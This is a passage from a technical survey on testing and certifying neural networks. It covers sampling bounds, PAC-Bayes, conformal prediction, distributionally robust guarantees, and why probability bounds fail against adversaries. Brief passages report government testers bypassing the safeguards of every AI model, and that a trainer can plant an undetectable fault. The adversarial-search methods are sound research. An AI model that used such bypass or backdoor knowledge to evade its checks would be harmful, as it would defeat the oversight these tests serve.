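Finally, the tester must not keep drawing new test sets until the network passes. If a network's failure rate is just above the limit, a test at 95% confidence has an almost 5% chance of passing it. A tester who draws a new test set after each failure has a better than even chance of approving the network within 14 attempts.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use a bound that remains valid however often the tester looks at it. The underlying idea is an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the failure rate is below u. Each test multiplies the wealth by

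1 + λ(u − Z)

where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the true rate is u or more, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20 and claim a rate below u with 95% confidence.

For u = 0.001 and λ = 1, the wealth reaches 20 after 2,998 tests without a failure, only three more than a fixed-size test needs. But one failure would cut the wealth to a thousandth of its value, so Li and colleagues average over bets of many sizes. They count only failures of a kind not seen before, because developers can often fix or prepare for the known kinds. The probability of a new kind of failure falls as testing reveals more kinds, so their method restarts the bet at different times.

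### Choosing a network on the same data

The ordinary bound is not valid for a network chosen by its results on the same sample. If 100 networks each have a failure rate of 0.3% and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes all 1,000 tests is 99.4%.

A simple correction divides the permitted error δ equally among the candidates. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence overall, the bound for a clean network rises from 0.30% to ln(100/0.05)/1,000, or 0.76%. This bound holds for all the candidates at once, so the developer can choose any of them after seeing the results.

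The shares can also be unequal. Before seeing the sample, the developer gives each possible network h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The bound for a clean network is then about

[ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)]/n

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to infinitely many networks and to networks that make some errors. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer fixes a distribution P over networks, called the prior, before seeing the sample, and may choose another distribution Q afterward. The bound is on the average failure rate of networks drawn from Q. It grows with KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. If Q always picks the same network h, this divergence is ln(1/P(h)).

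Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a version which, when no network in Q makes an error on the sample, becomes

average failure rate ≤ 1 − exp(−[KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)]/n)

Their prior gives more weight to networks with shorter descriptions. Fully describing a large network would take far too many bits for a useful bound, so they start from an existing safety classifier and train only a tiny adjustment to it. For one classifier with eight billion parameters, the adjustment takes 576 bits, or 80 if all layers share one scale. If the adjusted classifier made no errors on 10,000 examples, the error bound at 95% confidence would be 4.1% with 576 bits and 0.71% with 80.

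A separate test set of 10,000 clean examples would give a much tighter bound, 0.03%. But PAC-Bayes can use the same examples for both training and certification, which matters when labeled examples are scarce. The sample must still be i.i.d., and neither the prior nor the existing classifier may depend on it. The bound is therefore invalid if the existing classifier was trained on the certification examples.

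### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction changes the network's output instead of bounding its failure rate. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the usual version, the developer takes, say, 99 labeled examples not used in training and scores each by how badly the network's output fits the right label. For 90%, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold, and the set for a new input includes every label that scores no higher.

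If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, for any network and any distribution. Ties can only raise this probability. The set may be large if the network is poor, and a set with every possible label always contains the correct one but tells the user nothing.

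This guarantee averages over the draw of the 99 examples, so the coverage for a particular draw can be lower. With this many examples, coverage typically varies by about three percentage points. The guarantee also averages over inputs. If 5% of images are night scenes, the sets could miss the right label on all of them and still reach 90% overall by covering 94.7% of the rest.

### Failures too rare to test for

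Engineers knew the limits of testing long before neural networks were common in safety-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. A failure-free test would have to run three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

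Such requirements are not unreasonably strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1.

They also show that a Bayesian calculation gives the same answer unless the assessor starts with strong beliefs. Without such beliefs, after t₀ hours with no failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

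t₀/(t₀ + t)

This equals 1/2 when t = t₀, so an assessor must already have seen a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the problem. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted this trend to one program whose failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six repairs. To reach the required rate, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

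Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.32 years. For a flight controller with ten inputs a second, the same requirement means a failure rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even at a million tests a second, a failure-free test at 95% confidence would take about 34 years, and someone would have to supply about 10¹⁵ realistic inputs and judge the results. Looking back at their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but warn that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the judge of failures can be trusted.

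### Adding other evidence

Zhao and colleagues address the same difficulty for self-driving cars by adding evidence from outside road testing, such as simulations and the verification of simple safety subsystems. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, which an assessor can rarely justify. Their conservative method needs only partial beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below an engineering goal. It then uses whichever prior consistent with these beliefs gives the least favorable conclusion.

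Suppose that the goal is a rate of 10⁻⁸ and the assessor wants to claim a rate below 10⁻⁶. In the worst case after n clean tests, the rate is either exactly 10⁻⁸, with prior probability θ, or just above 10⁻⁶. The confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ / [θ(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ]

For a final confidence of 95%, this gives:

| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Clean tests needed |
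|---|---|
| 50% | 2.97 million |
| 80% | 1.57 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

The classical calculation needs about three million tests, so a prior confidence of 90% reduces the number of tests by a factor of four. That can make a moderate target feasible but not an extreme one. Zhao and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile as a likely target for self-driving cars. Even with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet a goal 100 times lower than this target, an assessor would need about 7.5 billion miles without a fatality. The result also depends heavily on the prior, and an overconfident assessor would not test at all, as the last row of the table shows.

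In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued for treating proofs and careful development as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that a system has no faults of the relevant kind. If that probability is 99%, the chance that the system ever fails in this way is at most 1%, however long it runs. No feasible amount of failure-free testing alone can support such a claim. But the 99% has to be justified, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The neural network verification competition now provides some such data, although its organizers may not detect every false proof.

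## Guarantees over a set of nearby distributions

A sampling bound covers only the distribution that produced the sample. The toy network, which wrongly outputs "stop" between 0.200 and 0.201, has an error rate of 0.001 on uniform inputs. If a sensor drifts and more readings land near 0.2, the rate could be many times higher. A distributionally robust specification allows for such changes by requiring a limit to hold for a whole set of distributions:

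for all Q in U: E_Q[loss(x)] ≤ c

E_Q is the average over inputs x drawn from Q, and the loss measures how bad the network's output is. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its average is the failure rate. U is the ambiguity set, which usually contains every distribution within a radius ρ of a reference distribution D. At ρ = 0 the set contains only D, so the specification is an ordinary distributional claim.

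### Moving inputs and reweighting them

The ambiguity set depends on how we measure the difference between two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of turning D into Q by moving inputs:

W(D, Q) = min E[cost(z, x)]

W is usually the smallest average distance between x and z over all ways of pairing inputs x from D with inputs z from Q.

A divergence compares probabilities and ignores distance. Let w(x) be the probability density of Q at x divided by that of D. Two common divergences are

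χ²(Q‖D) = E_D[(w(x) − 1)²]

KL(Q‖D) = E_D[w(x) ln w(x)]

Both are 0 if Q and D are the same. Both are infinite if Q gives any probability to inputs that D never produces.

### The worst case for a limited average movement

For the toy network, the worst distribution moves the inputs closest to the faulty band into it, because they have the least distance to travel. Moving every input within distance t on either side raises the error rate by 2t. These inputs travel t/2 on average, so the average movement over all inputs is 2t × t/2 = t². A budget of ρ therefore allows t = √ρ, and

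worst error = 0.001 + 2√ρ

With ρ = 0.0001, every input from 0.190 to 0.211 ends up in the band and the error rate is 0.021. That is 21 times the original rate, although the average input has moved by only a ten-thousandth of the range. The formula holds up to ρ = 0.04, at which point every input to the left of the band has been moved into it. A budget of about ρ = 0.34 is enough to move every input into the band.

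This calculation relied on knowing where the errors are. The general method puts a price λ on movement:

worst average loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_D[ sup over z of (loss(z) − λ·cost(z, x)) ] }

This is the Wasserstein dual. The supremum, written sup, is the largest value that the expression in brackets can reach or approach.

Half of the formula takes only a few lines to prove. Take any Q in the set and pair each x with its destination z, so that the average cost is at most ρ. Then λ(ρ − average cost) is not negative, and adding it to the average loss gives

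E[loss(z)] ≤ λρ + E[loss(z) − λ·cost(z, x)]

Replacing each destination with the best possible one cannot decrease the right-hand side. The result no longer depends on Q, so for any λ it is an upper bound for every distribution in the set. It is harder to prove that the best λ makes the bound exact. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states this result for continuous losses and costs.

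The toy network's error jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the band, but the formula is exact there too. For an input at distance s from the band, the best choice is to move into the band if that costs less than the 1 gained, so the supremum is the larger of 1 − λs and 0. Its average over uniform inputs is 0.001 + 1/λ, which gives

λρ + 0.001 + 1/λ

The minimum is at λ = 1/√ρ and equals 0.001 + 2√ρ, the same as before. For ρ = 0.0001, the best λ is 100. Setting λ to 50 or 200 gives a bound of 0.026, which is looser but still valid.

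For a fixed λ, samples from D give an estimate of the average with the usual sampling error. The supremum is difficult to compute because it requires a search of the whole input space for each sample. Sinha and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

### The worst case for a limited reweighting

Under a χ² limit, the worst distribution gives more weight to the failing inputs and less to all the others. Let p be the failure rate under D and q the rate under Q. The weight is q/p on failing inputs and (1 − q)/(1 − p) elsewhere, and the divergence works out as

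χ² = (q − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

With a limit of ρ on the divergence, the worst failure rate is therefore

q = p + √(ρp(1 − p))

as long as this is at most 1. For the toy network and ρ = 1, it is 0.001 + √0.000999, or about 0.033.

If p is 0, then q is 0 for every ρ, because a χ² or KL set cannot put probability where the reference has none. Sinha and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing Wasserstein sets, which can include inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose the generative model that never produced inputs between 0.19 and 0.21 spreads its inputs evenly over the rest of the range. The toy network's error rate is then 0 for every distribution in any χ² set around the model. A Wasserstein set with ρ = 0.0001 allows an error rate of about 0.009, which reveals the fault that the model's inputs missed.

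Which kind of set is better depends on the change. The table compares two changes to the toy network's uniform input distribution, both of which make the actual error rate 0.002. Each guarantee uses the smallest set that contains the new distribution.

| Change | χ² divergence | Error limit from the χ² set | Average movement | Error limit from the Wasserstein set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs above 0.5 no longer occur | 1 | 0.033 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
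| A sensor rounds inputs to the nearest 0.001 | Infinite | None | 0.00025 | 0.033 |

Sets defined by a divergence suit cases where familiar inputs become more or less common, as when a hospital starts to see more elderly patients. For small changes to the inputs themselves, such as those from a new camera, Wasserstein sets are suitable.

### Limiting the largest movement

A third kind of set limits the largest movement instead of the average. Every input may then move by up to r, and none can save its allowance for another. The worst distribution sends each input to the worst point in its own norm ball, so

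worst average loss = E_D[ sup over z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ r of loss(z) ]

This is the same adversary as in local robustness. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits group fairness over Wasserstein sets, notes the same reduction to ordinary robust optimization. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, proves a version for finite datasets, with a tiny allowance for a worst point just outside the ball.

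Certified accuracy is therefore also a guarantee over distributions. The first CIFAR-10 network in the verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255, so its accuracy is at least 66.04% on any distribution that results from changing each test image by at most 2/255 per pixel.

In this calculation each image keeps its original label when it moves. For the toy network, an input that starts just below 0.6 and crosses it therefore counts as an error if the network answers "stop", even though "stop" is correct at the new position. With the original labels, the worst error for movements of up to 0.01 is 0.041, which matches the certified accuracy of 95.9% found earlier. If inputs are instead labelled by the rule x ≥ 0.6 at their new positions, the worst error is 0.021. For an average movement of 0.0001, keeping the original labels raises the worst error from 0.021 to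 0.029.

A certificate for balls of radius r gives a weaker guarantee when only the average movement is limited. If the average is at most ρ, at most a share ρ/r of the inputs can move farther than r, so the worst error is at most the share without a certificate plus ρ/r. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) derives a term of this kind for sets of trajectories. For the CIFAR-10 network, an average movement of 0.2/255 means that at most a tenth of the images can move more than 2/255, so the accuracy is at least 56.04%. An average movement of 2/255 leaves no guarantee.

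This is more than an artifact of the proof, because an attacker with an average budget can leave alone the images that are already misclassified or too hard to change and use the whole budget on the rest. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) built such an attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. It searches for a nearby misclassified version of each image, then divides the budget to cause as many errors as possible. The table shows their results for one CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 8/255 alongside exact values for the toy network at radius 0.01. The toy network's outputs are judged by the rule at each input's new position.

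| What the radius limits | Toy network's worst accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No movement allowed | 99.9% | 84.59% |
| Largest movement | 97.9% | 55.54% |
| Root mean square movement | 89.3% | 25.19% |
| Average movement | 79.9% | 12.89% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are the lowest accuracies that any of the attacks produced. They are not certificates, because the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

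### Certificates for neural networks

Sinha and colleagues made the search inside the dual manageable by requiring a smooth loss. They penalized squared distance with a weight λ fixed in advance. If the slope of the loss changes slowly enough and λ is large enough, the quantity to maximize is concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation to make the loss smooth. A large λ corresponds to a small radius, so the method gives guarantees only for what they call "small to moderate" robustness.

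Sinha and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier had three convolutional layers and at least 99% test accuracy, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. At the chosen penalty, the search objective had a single peak for 98% of the training images. For the others, gradient ascent may stop below the maximum, which would make the certificate too optimistic. The plotted certificate was close to the measured worst loss near the radius used in training, but it omitted the sampling term. They acknowledge that this term may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

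Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoided smoothness conditions on the network by adding random noise to its input. Unlike randomized smoothing, the system needs only one noisy copy for each prediction, because the guarantee is about average accuracy and not about any single answer. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, an average movement of ρ can reduce accuracy by at most

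ψ(ρ) = 2Φ(ρ/(2σ)) − 1

ψ(ρ) is the largest difference that shifting the noise distribution by ρ can make to the probability of any event. If the movements differ in size but average ρ, the average loss of accuracy is still at most ψ(ρ), because ψ is concave. An average movement of 0.1σ lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and an average movement of σ lowers it by at most 38.

Noise with σ = 0.01 raises the toy network's ordinary error from 0.001 to about 0.009, mostly because it pushes inputs across the correct boundary at 0.6. But moving inputs by an average of 0.0001 can then add only 0.004, so the noisy network's error is at most 0.013, compared with 0.029 for the original network when labels stay with their inputs.

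Kumar and colleagues also measured distance by physical changes, such as how strongly an image's red, green and blue channels are scaled. A large color change can then count as a small distance even though it alters every pixel. For a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, they computed certificates from 100,000 samples, with 99.9% confidence, in about 25 seconds. One version keeps a single randomly chosen color channel and has a certified accuracy of 87.1% for color shifts of any size. The size probably doesn't matter because scaling a channel has no effect once the image's brightness is normalized.

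Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, tested leading classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. They compared attacks that limit how far each image can move with attacks that limit only the root mean square movement across images. Average accuracy was 57.66% under the first limit and 45.46% under the second at a radius of 8/255 per pixel, and 75.78% and 61.69% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Training against attacks with a per-image limit therefore gives considerably less protection when an attacker can share the budget between images.

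Bai and colleagues also estimated the worst-case accuracy from the slope of the loss, a method about 50 times faster than running an attack. The estimate is reliable only for very small radii. At a radius of 8/255, some of their lower bounds were higher than the accuracy measured under an actual attack, so those bounds were false.

### Recent bounds and their assumptions

A verifier's bound on how fast the network's scores change also gives a distributional guarantee. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, state it as

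average loss under Q ≤ average loss under D + ρKM

where K bounds how fast the network's output changes with the input, and M how fast the loss changes with the output. No search over z is necessary. But the error rate itself has no finite M, because an error appears suddenly. One solution is a loss that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the right label takes the lead. With the best choice of slope, this gives 0.029 for the toy network at ρ = 0.0001, which is exact when labels stay with their inputs. If the verifier could only prove K = 4 instead of the true value of 1, the bound would be 0.058.

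Gokavarapu and colleagues apply their formula to shifts in which the rule connecting inputs to labels stays fixed, but their proof holds the label constant while the input changes. For a network that always outputs "go", K is 0, so the formula implies that its error cannot increase. But moving an input from just below 0.6 to just above it makes a correct "go" wrong, and an average movement of 0.0001 can raise the network's error rate from 0.400 to 0.414. The bound is valid if each label stays with its original input.

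Chu proposes a tighter bound based on how much the loss can grow when any data point moves by up to a distance t. The bound is the value at ρ of the lowest concave curve above this growth. If the loss can grow by √t, the slope of the growth is infinite at t = 0, so the previous formula is useless, but Chu's bound at ρ = 0.0001 is 0.01. For the plain error rate, however, even a single data point at the edge of a faulty region makes this bound uninformative.

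Le and colleagues prove that at any positive radius, the worst-case cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can favor a classifier with a worst-case error near 100% over one with a worst-case error of 0. With ten labels, a correct answer with all the scores almost equal has a cross-entropy of about 2.30, while a wrong answer can have a loss as low as 0.69 if the right label narrowly loses to one rival and the other eight are far behind. Still, every wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so dividing a proved limit on cross-entropy by 0.69 gives a limit on the error rate.

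### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction normally assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, extend it to an ambiguity set that allows two kinds of change. Every example may move by up to ε, as with small sensor errors, and a share β of the examples may also change in any way, as when a new group of users arrives.

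The calculation is simple because conformal prediction uses only one score per example. If a movement of ε changes the score by at most e, then each new score is at most e higher than the original, except for a share β of the examples. The developer can compensate by aiming for 90% + β coverage under the old distribution and adding e to the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90%, a β of 5% moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th, plus e. Coverage on the original distribution is then at least 95%, and the unrestricted changes can lower it by at most 5 points, which keeps it at 90% or above. If β reaches 10%, no finite threshold is enough and the prediction set has to include every label.

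*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) covers the case in which every value may move but β is 0. In that case, both methods in the title add the radius to the result, along with a separate allowance for the limited number of calibration examples. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses Aolaritei and colleagues' set to plan safely when the surroundings differ from those in training.

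Guarding against every distribution in the set can make the predictions too broad to be useful. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, instead train the network to reduce a Wasserstein bound on the loss of coverage. They also give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Across six datasets, the prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method, but a reduced coverage gap of 3.2% remained.

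### Shifts produced by a generative model

Fog and snow are hard to describe as a movement of pixel values. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generative model to produce altered versions of an image, controlled by a short list of numbers z. They then fix one image x₀ and verify

for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ: F(G(x₀, z)) = y₀

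where G is the generative model, F(x) is the classifier's label for x and y₀ is the correct label. Despite the paper's title, this is a pointwise claim with a different kind of ball. It contains no probabilities and no ambiguity set, and it covers only versions of x₀.

They tested the first 100 correctly classified images for each change. The table gives the number for which they proved the claim:

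| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Brightness, MNIST | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear, MNIST | 76 | 4 | 0 |

Each type of change has its own generative model, which scales z separately for each image, so the same δ can mean a slight change in one case and a drastic one in another. These rows therefore do not show that fog is more dangerous than a change in brightness.

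Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, but reply that a failed proof produces a counterexample image that a person can inspect. If the image looks unrealistic, the fault is in the generative model, and more training data may correct it. This check is useful, but a successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect.

### Choosing and checking the radius

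Every guarantee over an ambiguity set assumes that the set contains the distribution the system encounters in use. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow the set's radius to be either a requirement chosen by the designer or an estimate from data with a stated confidence. The data must include inputs from actual use, because the test set gives no information about how large the later shift will be.

With such inputs, it is much easier to show that a radius is too small than that it is large enough. When the transport cost is distance, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a function's averages under them, over all functions with a slope of at most 1. A single such function can therefore show that a radius is too small, if its averages differ by more than that radius. For example, if the toy network's average input rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the Wasserstein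 distance is at least 0.01. An unchanged average input doesn't show that the radius is large enough, because another function's averages might differ by much more.

Comparing whole images does not work well either. Imagine two sets of 10,000 noise images, where each image has 3,072 independent values spread uniformly from 0 to 1. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the Wasserstein distance between their underlying distributions is 0. But even with the best pairing, each image is about 22 from its partner in Euclidean distance, whereas changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by 1.74. The problem is less extreme for real photographs because their pixel values are closely related. Still, the general bound that Bai and colleagues use for the distance between N samples and their source shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images,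 n is 3,072, so halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, times as many samples.

This problem affects only guarantees that depend on the distance between a sample and the true distribution. Kumar and colleagues need only the average accuracy under D, which ordinary sampling estimates equally well in any number of dimensions. The objection that a deep network's slope bound is too large to be useful also doesn't apply to their method, because the smoothness comes from the noise. The noise lowers accuracy on unshifted inputs, and the certificate applies only to the system with noise.

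Engineering knowledge sometimes provides a radius without any data from use. If a manufacturer guarantees that a sensor is never wrong by more than 0.0005, the largest movement is 0.0005 and the toy network's worst error is 0.002. Without such knowledge, a developer can report the largest tolerable shift and let users judge whether it is realistic. For an error limit of 5%, the toy network tolerates an average movement of 0.0006. This guarantee is still stronger than an ordinary sampling bound, which allows no shift. But it does not protect against someone who can submit any input, because no radius limits that person's choices.

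### When the right answers change

The correct labels can change while the input distribution stays the same. Suppose new traffic rules require "stop" from 0.5 upwards instead of 0.6. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new input distributions is 0, but the toy network's error rate rises from 0.001 to 0.101.

Most of the Wasserstein certificates exclude this case by definition. Sinha, Kumar, Bai, Le and their colleagues assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label, so every distribution in their sets has the same share of each label as the original. The new rule raises the share of "stop" from 40% to 50%, so no radius is large enough to include the new distribution. A change in the correct labels that preserves these shares can fall within the set, because an example can keep its label while its input changes. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume a fixed labeling rule and point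 out that unlabeled inputs from the new distribution cannot show whether the rule has changed.

Aolaritei and colleagues' sets of distributions can include changed labels, because they cover inputs and labels together and allow a share β of the examples to change in any way. The new traffic rule changes the right answer for a tenth of the inputs, so β would have to be at least 10%. With a target coverage of 90%, the method can then only return the prediction set containing every label. A user with labeled examples from after the change can do much better by recalibrating.

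## Why probability bounds fail against chosen inputs

Sampling bounds and guarantees over nearby distributions both apply only when inputs come from certain distributions. Someone who can submit any input does not have to draw from those distributions.

### One input in place of a distribution

Let B be the set of inputs on which a network fails. An attacker who always submits the same input z replaces the input distribution with a single point. The failure rate is then 1 if z is in B and 0 if it is not. Over all possible distributions Q on the input space,

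max over Q of Pr[x is in B] = 1 if B contains any input, and 0 if B is empty

The failure rate p that the tester measured does not appear in this formula. The toy network has an error rate of 0.001 on uniform inputs, but it is wrong every time someone submits 0.2005. A limit that has to hold for every distribution is therefore a global claim.

A bound of one in a million says only how rare failing inputs are under the tested distribution. Suppose that a share a of all inputs comes from attackers who know a failing input, and the rest comes from D. The failure rate becomes

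(1 − a)p + a

If a network fails on one in a million test inputs, and one in 10,000 inputs in deployment comes from an attacker who always finds a failure, the overall failure rate is about 101 times the tested rate. Nearly all of that rate depends on the share of inputs that come from attackers, which cannot be estimated from the test set.

### Repeated random tries

Attackers do not always know a failing input. The least capable kind draws inputs from D, as the tester did, and keeps trying. The probability of at least one failure in k independent tries is

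1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = one in a million, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% |

The same formula gives the tester's upper bound u after n clean tests, with (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is u, an attacker making n random tries has a 95% chance of success. Clean tests therefore offer almost no assurance against an equal number of random tries. To keep the attacker's chance at 5% or below, the tester needs about 58 clean tests for every try, so a million tries would require 58 million tests.

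The chance that someone finds a failure grows with the total number of attempts by all users, and a fixed network gives the same wrong output to anyone who reuses the input that caused it. Limiting attempts per account helps only if attackers cannot open many accounts or share what they find. Most attackers also find failures more often than random draws from D would, because they can concentrate on inputs that look likely to fail.

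### Finding a failing input

Whether a failing input exists is a separate question from how hard it is to find. Gilmer and colleagues showed that testing and searching can give very different answers. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell which of two spheres a point lies on, using artificial data in 500 dimensions and spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, which bounds its error rate below 1.5 in ten million at 95% confidence.

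A search then started from random points and adjusted each one for up to 1,000 steps to increase the network's loss, while keeping it on the same sphere. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while two random points there are typically about 1.41 apart. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, so these errors were part of the data distribution, even though random testing had never found them.

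A simpler network in the same study makes the contrast starker. It computes

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

where z is a rotated copy of the input, and answers "outer sphere" if the result is above 1. It is right everywhere exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, because the wrong values average out at a typical point. At a million random tests a second, the expected wait for a failure is about three million years. (A figure caption gives 394 wrong values and a rate of 10⁻¹¹, which would shorten the wait to just over a day.) Someone who can read the weights needs no search at all. If α₁ is 1.2, the point with z₁ = 1 and every other coordinate 0 is on the inner sphere, and the network puts it on the outer one.

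The same design could avoid failing inputs, since it learned all 500 values correctly when it trained on a fresh sample at every step. But when Gilmer and colleagues started another network with correct values and trained it further, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, and its worst loss rose while its average loss kept falling.

The worst-case hardness of finding a failing input gives little protection, because a simple search often finds one in ordinary networks. Defenders can still make the search take longer. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested AI models' safeguards. Its testers could bypass the safeguards of every system, but the time they needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations,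 roughly a 40-fold increase. This helps against attackers with limited time, but a claim that no bypass exists would still be false.

Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a fault that no feasible amount of testing will detect.

### When the attacker can only make small changes

Many attackers are limited in what they can submit. Someone who wants a particular photograph to pass a filter, for example, has to keep it recognizable, so success depends on how close that photograph is to an input the filter gets wrong. In some high-dimensional spaces, most inputs are close to an error even when the error rate is low, because of an effect called concentration of measure.

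For a set E of inputs, let E_ε contain every input within distance ε of E. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, use the function

h(p, ε) = smallest possible Pr[x is in E_ε], over all sets E with Pr[x is in E] ≥ p

Let h(p, ε) be the minimum, over all sets of inputs with probability p, of the probability that a random input is within ε of the set. For any classifier with error rate p, a random input is then within ε of an error with probability at least h(p, ε). A distribution is concentrated if h is close to 1 even for small p and ε.

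The sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is the standard example. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. The set of errors that stays farthest from the other points, on average, is a cap, meaning all points whose first coordinate exceeds some value t. A cap has probability p when t is about Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n. Most points have a first coordinate near 0, so they are about t away from the cap. For any classifier, then,

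average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n

| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| One in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance to the nearest error. This effect does not occur in one dimension. The toy network's faulty band has probability 0.001, and inputs are on average 0.34 away from it.

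Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the sphere data and found that their errors were about as far from typical points as the formula allows. This was true even of an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On these data, the only way to move errors much farther away is to make them drastically rarer.

A related theorem covers images as points in a cube with sides of length 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it for a class whose probability density never exceeds U, when the classifier gives that class's label to less than half of the cube. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a different label with probability at least

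1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

For U = 2 and ε = 1, this is 98.6%, although opposite corners of a 3,072-dimensional cube are 55 apart. The theorem counts every change of label, including correct ones such as the toy network's change at 0.6, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. It shows that inputs with other labels are close, but those labels may be correct.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

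Both results assume that the data are spread widely. On the sphere every point is equally likely, and in the cube the density has a fixed limit. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed much more tightly. If some classifier is right throughout the ball of radius ε around all but a share δ of inputs, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a region with volume at most

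C·exp(−nε)

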